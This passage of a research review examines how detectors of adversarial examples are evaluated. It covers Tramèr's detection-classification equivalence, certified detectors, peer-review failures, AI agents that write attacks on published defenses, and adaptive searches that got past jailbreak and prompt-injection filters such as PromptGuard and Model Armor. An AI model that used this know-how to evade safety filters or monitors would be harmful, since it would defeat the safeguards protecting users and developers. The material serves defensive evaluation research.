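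The exception is the noise test by Roth and colleagues, which passed the check even though logit matching had reduced its detection rate to zero. It passed because its designers had reported a fairly poor result against their own adaptive attack. Their best-known figures, 99.1 percent detection with 0.2 percent false positives, would have failed the check unless the classifier mislabeled about a fifth of clean images. A detector can therefore pass the check easily if its designers report a mediocre result from a weak attack.

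Yin and colleagues' detector also shows that the check can expose a claim that is too good to be true but miss a more modest claim that is also wrong. The detector's $L_2$ claim fails the check. The robust accuracies its designers reported at an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, 30 and 55 percent, pass easily against the 79 percent that a classifier reached at 4/255, but the corrected attack showed that both were too high.

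### Does it matter that the classifier is so slow?

The obvious objection is that nobody could run the classifier in the theorem. Even within an $L_\infty$ distance of 4/255, an exhaustive search would cover about $10^{2931}$ versions of a CIFAR-10 image. It may not be surprising that a classifier with this much computing power would beat existing ones.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn computing power into robustness without more data. Schmidt and colleagues had already proved that, on one artificial task, a more robust classifier requires more data no matter how much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100 percent robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalizing to new ones. The 2023 classifier at the top of the older RobustBench table used 50 million extra synthetic images.

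Later evidence suggests that robustness improves slowly with more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That estimate is for training, whereas the classifier in the theorem uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. Tramèr argues that such a classifier should be weaker than one with unlimited computation during training.

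A designer could also try an approximate version of the search. Attacks on detectors routinely use gradients to find accepted images near rejected ones, which is also the task in step 2 of the construction. If the detector is as robust as its designers claim, any accepted image the search finds will be classified correctly. A misclassified one is a successful attack on the detector. An approximate search has no guarantee, because it might find nothing and an attacker could look for altered images that make it fail. But a designer who believes a very strong detection result has good reason to try it, since it might produce a record-breaking classifier.

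A detector could still work for reasons that no classifier can exploit efficiently. Tramèr concludes only that the comparison casts doubt on the published results, and he asks designers who stand by their results to claim the breakthrough in classification as well.

### Results from fixed attacks

The second objection is that the theorem requires robustness to every change within the budget, but most of the fourteen papers based their claims on tests against only a few fixed attacks. Tramèr says in a footnote that he treats those results as approximations of the worst case.

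This check is fair if a paper presents its detector as a defense, but less fair if the designers meant something narrower, as Ma and colleagues did. When a claim fails the check, the detection rate may still be accurate for the attacks in the paper.

The conversion formula can also give a wrong result when the detector is tested against fixed attacks. Suppose a designer tries five attacks and each gets past the detector on a different 5 percent of images. The false negative rate is 5 percent for every attack, but an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on 25 percent of images, which is the rate the formula should use.

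The distances cause a similar problem. For Feinman and colleagues, the table lists an $L_2$ distance of 2.7, which matches the average distance of the examples in their paper. Because this is an average rather than a perturbation budget, they never claimed to detect every change up to 2.7.

### Repeating the comparison with newer classifiers

The standard rises as classifiers improve, so a claim that looked impossible in 2021 might look ordinary later. So far the standard has not risen much. The 2024 paper on scaling laws also reported a classifier with about 74 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about three points above the previous best. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that classifier, WideResNet-94-16, first on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in the same ranking, and the newest dates from 2024.

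Given these figures, Roth and colleagues' claim of 66 percent at 8/255 looks even less remarkable than before. The theorem compares it with a classifier at 4/255, but the 2024 classifier exceeds 66 percent at the full 8/255 without rejecting any inputs. The claim is still wrong even though it looks less remarkable, so the check becomes less useful as classifiers improve.

The stronger claims still fail this check. A 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues implies a classifier with 81 percent accuracy at a distance of 10/255, and Yingzhen Li and colleagues' detector implies one with 80 percent at 13/255. The 2024 classifier has about 74 percent accuracy at 8/255, and its accuracy cannot be higher at a larger distance. A 2019 detector by Ma and Liu implies 96 percent at 2/255, which is above the 2023 leader's 93.27 percent on unaltered images.

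These comparisons are slightly biased against the detectors, because the ranking covers models submitted for 8/255, and a classifier trained for 2/255 or 13/255 might do better at that distance. The $L_2$ claims are harder to update, since the RobustBench list for $L_2$ uses a distance of 0.5. That list can be used to check a detector tested at 1.0, but checking Miller and colleagues' detector would require a result at 1.45.

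Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. The scaling laws predict that it will level off near 90 percent at 8/255. A small study with human participants found a similar limit, because about 10 percent of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. If that is right, a detector paper that implies robust accuracy much above 90 percent at 16/255 conflicts with this limit as well as with the current record for classifiers.

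### Detectors with proofs

Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof for each image, so their results do not depend on the strength of the attack used to evaluate them. They provide a direct test of whether detection works against perturbations about twice as large as those classification can withstand.

In 2021 Sheikholeslami and colleagues published a certified detector that adds an "abstain" class to the network. To certify an image, they show that no allowed change can make a wrong class score higher than both the true class and the abstain class. Checking every change individually is impossible, so they use interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. These bounds are loose, so the method sometimes fails to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

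Tramèr compared this detector on CIFAR-10 with a certified classifier that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had published in 2020.

| Detector's $L_\infty$ distance | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The results agree closely with the theorem, although two pairs of numbers are not much evidence. Both defenses also rely on interval bound propagation, so they may fall short for the same reason. Tramèr adds that the theorem is less informative here because unlimited computation clearly helps with certification. Given enough time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every allowed image.

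Certified detectors have since improved. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) gave the network several abstain classes instead of one. At first most of the extra classes went unused, and a network with ten did worse than a network with one. After they added a penalty for unused classes, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 5 percentage points higher than with a single abstain class. This gain can't be added to the 37 percent in the table, because it comes from comparing their own networks with each other.

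Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, looked for a detector that would be fast enough to use, since they considered Tramèr's construction too expensive. Their method uses the margin $q(x)$, the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If the network's outputs can change at most $L$ times as fast as its input, then an adversarial example $\hat{x}$ within an $L_2$ distance of $\epsilon$ satisfies

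$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\, L\, \epsilon - q(x).$$

An adversarial example therefore has a small margin, and the detector rejects images whose margin is too small. The formula includes the margin of the original image, but a deployed detector has no access to that image, so practical versions estimate its margin.

On a CIFAR-10 network designed to have $L = 1$, they report that the certified version detects every adversarial example, at the following cost:

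| $L_2$ distance | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

Robust accuracy with detection can't exceed the share of clean images that the detector accepts, so it is at most 5 percent at a distance of 1.0. The uncertified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 66 percent at a distance of 0.85. A detection rate of 100 percent is believable here because the detector also rejects so many clean images.

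The paper's uncertified results deserve more caution. On ImageNet, with a standard network that had no robust training, one version detected 99.3 percent of attacks at an $L_2$ distance of 1.0, with 26.6 percent false positives. If the network mislabels about 20 percent of clean photographs, the conversion formula gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 53 percent. An adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's survey had 54 percent at a distance of 0.5. The claim would mean that an ordinary network plus a detector nearly matches a record that took years of work on robust training. The 99.3 percent detection rate was measured against a fixed iterative attack. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that maximizes the wrong class's margin. It rarely got past the detector, but its loss did not include the detector's estimates.

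### The cost of rejecting altered images

Robust accuracy with detection counts the rejection of any altered image as a success, however small the change. Chen and colleagues object that a detector can therefore score well while rejecting images with tiny changes. Their example is CCAT, a 2020 method that trains classifiers to have low confidence in altered images. On MNIST at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.4, it rejected only 1.82 percent of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5 percent. But for 99.3 percent of the test digits, it rejected at least one version with changes of 0.02 or less. If a self-driving car used such a system to read traffic signs, an attacker could use tiny changes to trigger rejections and force a human to take over.

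They propose counting a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction $\alpha$ of the budget, and plotting the result for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's measure, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is robust accuracy with every rejection counted as an error. The curve for CCAT would fall almost to zero once $\alpha$ reached 0.05, which is a change of 0.02 out of a budget of 0.4.

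The theorem does not cover some kinds of attack, such as adversarial patches, where the attacker can change a small area of an image in any way. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof relies on.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) replaces the fixed distance with a three-round exchange between a defender and an attacker, both with limited resources. It shows that detecting adversarial inputs and handling them correctly are again equivalent for classification. For generative tasks with many correct answers, it constructs cases in which a defender can handle such inputs correctly but, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, cannot detect them.

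## Why peer review accepted these evaluations and which remedies have been tried

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown that more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples do not work. Peer review may not be to blame for every broken detector, since Carlini and Wagner cite five of the seven papers in their 2017 round as preprints. Most papers in the later rounds, however, came from established conferences, where reviewers had accepted the evaluations.

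### What reviewers could see

Some errors were visible in the papers themselves. In 2018, the NeurIPS conference gave a spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers, to a paper on a detector called Attacks Meet Interpretability. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) reports that the detector was tested only on adversarial examples, so its reported accuracy did not account for false positives.

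Most of the other errors were harder to see. A reviewer who doubted a new detector had little to compare it with. Other researchers had either broken the earlier detectors or never attacked them, so beating one by a few points proved little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 checklist, includes checking that nobody has broken the work used for comparison. Tramèr's comparison with robust classifiers would have given reviewers a better standard, but he didn't publish it until 2022.

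A long table of attacks can also make an evaluation look more thorough than it is. The checklist warns against running many nearly identical attacks, such as the basic iterative method and PGD. If ten attacks all use a loss that leaves out the detector, none of them is optimized to evade it. Reviewers can easily count the attacks, but they need to know how each one works to tell whether it adds anything.

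Space limits made this worse. Many conferences allowed about eight pages, and according to the checklist, a full description of a defense can be hard to fit. The details that determined whether an attack was strong, such as its exact loss and step size, often appeared only in an appendix or in the code.

### The cost of checking a claim

Reviewers often had no code to run. For seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 round, Carlini and Wagner could not get the code even after writing to the designers. Rebuilding a defense is slow, and in the 2018 round Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them, according to the 2019 checklist. Access to code had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues obtained it for all thirteen defenses they studied, either from a public release or by asking.

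Published code does not always run, however. To build a collection of defenses for AI agents to attack, Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and selected 211 varied defenses with public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could get only 46 (22 percent) running. Most failures had ordinary causes, such as outdated libraries or missing instructions, and the team stresses that it is not calling those papers wrong. Reviewers would probably have had more success when the code was new, but the claims become hard to check within a few years.

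Researchers also get little credit for checking published defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues write that the academic community typically does not regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A flawed detector can therefore go unchallenged until someone finds enough other flawed defenses to publish the attacks together.

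Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in one paper, but in the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer listed the attacks' reliance on existing techniques as a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues had presented this lack of new techniques as a finding, because it showed that the tools for a proper evaluation already existed and designers were not using them well. Another reviewer, a self-described security expert, thought the paper was important because it showed the low quality of the defense papers that conferences were accepting.

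The burden of proof fell on whoever doubted the defense. The objection that a stronger attack might exist applies to every defense without a proof of robustness, so it is a weak reason to reject any particular paper. To support the objection, a reviewer would have needed a working attack, which could take weeks to develop. The 2019 checklist instructs designers to do this work themselves, by changing their mindset once the defense is finished and trying as hard as they can to show that it fails. But designers have a reason not to succeed, because a working attack may keep their paper from being published.

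### Why adaptive testing did not end the problem

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. This estimate is rough. They cite earlier re-evaluations for the first two figures, and these covered seven papers and nine defenses respectively, so "a third" may mean three defenses. The 2017 figure also depends on what counts as adaptive. At least four of the seven papers described an attacker who knew about the detector, although these attacks were weak or left out part of the defense. The increase is probably real, but part of it may reflect better attacks rather than a new awareness that attackers adapt.

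In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues found that designers were still testing their defenses inadequately, commonly reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without working out what needed to change. They suspect that attack papers were partly responsible, because these usually presented only the final, successful attack and left out the failed attempts and the reasoning behind it, so readers didn't learn how to design an attack for a new defense. When Tramèr and colleagues described their own attacks on thirteen defenses, they included their initial guesses and failed attempts.

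Once reviewers expected an adaptive attack, a weak one could satisfy them. One of the NeurIPS reviewers worried that designers might "intentionally or unintentionally" neglect strong adaptive attacks.

The 2017 re-evaluation also unintentionally gave later designers a paper to cite when they tested only against an oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak opponent. According to the 2019 checklist, which Carlini co-wrote, the two regret not making this purpose explicit and discourage researchers from citing the paper in support of such limited tests.

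### Written guidelines

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 paper with five recommendations for designers:

- use a strong iterative attack, and don't rely on the fast gradient sign method or JSMA alone;
- show that an attacker who knows about the detector also fails;
- report both true and false positive rates;
- test on more than MNIST;
- release the source code.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" acknowledges that many of its recommendations for evaluating defenses may seem obvious, but notes that most of the papers it examined followed none of them. Reviewers can check most of these recommendations by reading a submission, and doing so would have exposed many of the early errors.

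The five recommendations are less useful for judging the quality of the adaptive attack. Yin and colleagues came close to meeting all five when they evaluated their per-class detectors. They ran long PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 against both the classifier and the detectors, considered a range of false positive rates, and released their code. But their attack loss still rewarded a high score from a detector that the system was not using.

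The 2019 checklist is much longer and sorts its advice by how serious and how common each flaw is. Many of its items compare one attack result with another, as the warning signs of gradient masking do. It also suggests testing any new attack on a defense that is known to be broken, which is an easy way to find bugs in the attack.

These comparisons are good at exposing a weak search. They are less reliable when the attack optimizes a badly chosen loss, because more steps and a larger budget can still improve that loss and produce all the expected patterns. The checklist describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and notes that some of the strongest defenses of the time, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not meet all of them. Its first item warns against following the list mindlessly.

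The checklist's effect is hard to judge. *Indicators of Attack Failure* claims that researchers mostly neglected it, citing the thirteen defenses broken in 2020, which it says came out after the checklist. The dates only partly support this. The checklist appeared in February 2019, and Tramèr and colleagues date one of the thirteen defenses to 2018, seven to 2019 and five to 2020. The designers of the earlier defenses had little or no chance to use the checklist. The five from 2020 are a fairer test, and their evaluations were also inadequate.

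### Automated checks on the attack

A program can run some of these checks without relying on the designer's judgment. *Indicators of Attack Failure*, by Pintor and colleagues, describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, each with a measurement for detecting it.

| Problem | What triggers the warning | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the gradient |
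| Noisy loss | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over random samples |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later failure | Keep the best image |
| Search ended too soon | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | Adjust the step size or add steps |
| Part of the defense left out | The image fools a simplified system but not the real one | Change the loss |
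| Search stuck | The attack fails with no limit on distortion | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the third problem in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries, so an evaluator could have made this error while using standard software correctly.

The fixes for the first four problems are fairly mechanical. Pintor and colleagues say the last two are hard to automate because fixing them requires designing a better loss, and these two matter most for detectors. An oblivious attack on a detector is a clear case of the fifth problem. The warning appears whenever the detector rejects an image that fools the classifier, whether the detector is strong or the attack did not account for it. The warning therefore means that the test was uninformative, not that the detector is weak.

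The sixth check may also catch some badly chosen losses. Yang and colleagues' speech detector would have triggered it, because their attack sometimes failed even with unlimited distortion. None of the six checks covers false positives or whether the perturbation budget makes sense. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that none remain.

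Zimmermann and colleagues' test plants an adversarial example and checks whether the attack finds it. It requires no theory about what went wrong. In the most extreme case, the designers' attack found the planted example only 4 percent of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues correctly froze some of the network's layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found it every time. The test would suit peer review well because a reviewer can ask for its single score without knowing how to break the defense. As with the other checks, some inadequate attacks still pass.

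### Standard attack suites

Another approach is to make every designer run the same strong attacks. AutoAttack, the usual suite for robust classifiers, removes much of the freedom to choose poor settings. Two reviewers of Tramèr and colleagues' paper asked why such a suite could not replace custom attacks, and one pointed out that several of the thirteen defenses had failed after little more than retuning PGD. The replies convinced at least one reviewer, who wrote afterward that the custom attacks beat AutoAttack in many cases.

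A fixed attack suite is particularly poorly suited to detectors. Tramèr and colleagues sort their attacks by theme, and one theme is changing what the attack optimizes. Attacks on all five defenses that could reject inputs needed this change, compared with one of the other eight. AutoAttack's losses were designed for classifiers, so running it on the classifier and passing the results to a detector is another oblivious test. *A Few Large Shifts* sensibly uses AutoAttack only as one of its standard attacks and runs separate attacks against the detector.

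### AI agents that try to break defenses

Unlike a suite of attacks, an AI agent could in principle read the code of a new defense and write an attack for it. To test this in *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents 51 implementations of published defenses, including some detectors, and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within a fixed budget. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

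General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The team then built an agent that splits the job into four steps, much as a human attacker would. The best model in the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 published defenses running in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It carried out a one-step attack on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. When a defense masked its gradients, the agents never found a correct fix.

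In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report better results. The table combines figures from both versions.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Published defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns comes largely from messy code. In the first version, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old release of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that release lacked. Reviewers would have less trouble with this because they would be looking at newly written code.

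The first version's agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, cheap enough for a conference to run them on every submission. Reviewers could easily confirm a successful attack by feeding the altered images to the defense. That would not always be conclusive, since Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings. A failed attack would be very weak evidence that a defense works, because even the best combination failed to break 63 percent of the published defenses, and other researchers had already broken several defenses in the collection.

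### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and always need tuning to the defense. This still holds in the sense that no fixed procedure works on every defense, which the results with AutoAttack support. But it is now doubtful that only a human expert can do the tuning, since the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* did it for a minority of published defenses in 2025, and later models are considerably better at programming.

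*Claudini* (2026) provides the strongest newer evidence, although it concerns language models. Its researchers had AI agents write, test and improve attack algorithms in a loop, starting from a library of more than 30 existing ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that works as a detector by labeling messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best algorithm got up to 80 percent of a set of harmful requests past it, compared with less than 50 percent for the best existing method. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best existing algorithm with automatically tuned settings.

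Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known attacks, and new ideas were rare. Agents that started with only one known method did far worse. Tramèr and colleagues had also used known tools to break the thirteen defenses they studied, so relying on known attacks is less of a limitation than it seems.

The larger gap in *Claudini* is that the researchers chose the objective and the agents only searched for better ways to reach it. Designers of image detectors often chose the wrong objective when evaluating them. *Claudini* argues that such a search should become the minimum for evaluating any defense. This seems reasonable, since it would catch undertuned attacks with little human effort, but if the loss is inconsistent, even a thorough search would still make the detector look more robust than it is.

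### Are these errors still common?

Nobody seems to have published a recent count of how many detector papers still make these errors. The search behind *AutoAdvExBench* covered far more papers than any re-evaluation, but it recorded whether the code ran and whether an agent could break it, not what was wrong with the original tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks then break them, but its examples of broken defenses end in 2020, so it does not show how recent papers compare.

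Some newer papers report much more than the early ones did. *A Few Large Shifts* states the objective, budget and false positive rate for each adaptive attack, so readers can see that robustness was still falling at the largest weight tested. Better reporting can let readers spot an error without running a new attack, though it doesn't prevent errors.

The closest thing to a recent audit is *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers a neighboring field. It finds that most security evaluations of AI agents test a fixed attack strategy and that most leave out false positives, though it doesn't give a count of papers. Both are among the errors that Carlini and Wagner described in image detectors nine years earlier.

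### Detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injections

Developers now use detectors for language models too, often placing a filter in front of the model to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or other document that gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

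In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses against these two threats. In the original evaluations of most of these defenses, almost no attacks had succeeded. Four were filters: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. An automated adaptive search got past PIGuard 71 percent of the time and past each of the other three more than 90 percent of the time. The filters already had more false positives than the other defenses, and many of the successful inputs looked harmless, so a stricter threshold would have blocked many more ordinary inputs.

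The twelve defenses are not a random sample, and several of the researchers, including Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the image re-evaluations. The automated attacker received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which users of a real product might not. But in a public contest with more than 500 participants, people with only limited information and feedback also got past the defenses they faced. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

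Keeping the defense secret again helped only a little. MELON, another of the twelve, detects injections by running the model a second time with a different task that the attacker is not supposed to know. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and 95 percent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues say that evaluation of language-model defenses is worse than evaluation of image defenses was a decade ago. The claim is harsh but plausible, because even the weak early tests on images usually computed new adversarial examples for the network under test, while many language-model papers reuse a fixed set of prompts that worked on older models. Designers who run an optimization attack usually copy one unchanged from an earlier paper.

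Designers of text defenses have a technical excuse that designers of image detectors did not have. No attack on text is as fast and reliable as PGD is on images, because words can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can. On a selected group of defenses, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them. A convincing test may therefore need skilled people, whom most academic groups can't afford. Nasr and colleagues suggest that designers at least spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand and make it easy for others to try.

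Success is also harder to measure. An image attack works if the label is wrong, but deciding whether a model's answer is harmful takes judgment, which researchers often leave to another model. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, checked 40 answers that one such judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of practical harm. An attack success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

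Newer defenses that monitor an agent's actions instead of its input might do better, but if they fail as the earlier ones did, "the field is repeating its mistake", according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). The paper sets out a protocol for testing these defenses with an attacker who knows their rules. The protocol also measures how much useful work the agent can still do and how often it must ask the user for approval.

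### False refusals in language-model detectors

Some newer work does report how often a detector blocks harmless prompts. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak detector, measures this on four collections of harmless prompts and counts an attack as successful only if it gets past both the detector and the model. It also includes several attacks that it calls adaptive. These are published methods, many of which adjust a prompt in response to the model's answers, and not attacks designed around this particular detector, so the word "adaptive" in a results table needs the same scrutiny as it did for images. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak detectors, found that detectors that judge a whole conversation tend to block fewer harmless prompts, and that detectors built from language models were only modestly able to catch prompt injections.

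Tehabsim and colleagues report false positives in the most detail. They tested four detectors based on a language model's internal activity, using four models and twelve families of jailbreak. The table shows average results for one model, Llama-3, with thresholds set on real users' prompts. The tests used adapted versions of GradSafe and HiddenDetect, so the figures are not a fair ranking.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives |
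|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |

MTK has the highest AUC but catches fewer than half as many attacks as the linear probe at a 1 percent false positive rate. Some failures are larger than the averages show. For one family of jailbreaks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 but caught 0.2 percent of attacks at the 5 percent threshold. On Llama-2, its detection rate for the same family rose from 11 to 100 percent as the false positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent.

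When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to reject 5 percent of a curated set of harmless instructions, it rejected between 12 and 27 percent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold fixed the false positive rate but lowered detection. For GradSafe on the model Mistral, the average detection rate fell from 75 to 35 percent.

They also found a version of the old problem of detectors learning particular attacks. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of known harmless and harmful ones. Adding prompts built like the family it had missed on Llama-3 raised detection of that family from 0.2 to 100 percent but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of both that family and the others. Results also depended on the random seed that selects the bank's prompts. Out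 of about 50 seeds, the ones in MTK's public release ranked first by average AUC on three of the models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the designers chose these seeds, but recommend reporting results for several banks.

All of these detection rates come from published jailbreaks whose creators did not try to evade the detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge this and leave adaptive attacks out of their study, so an attacker who targeted the detectors could lower the rates further.
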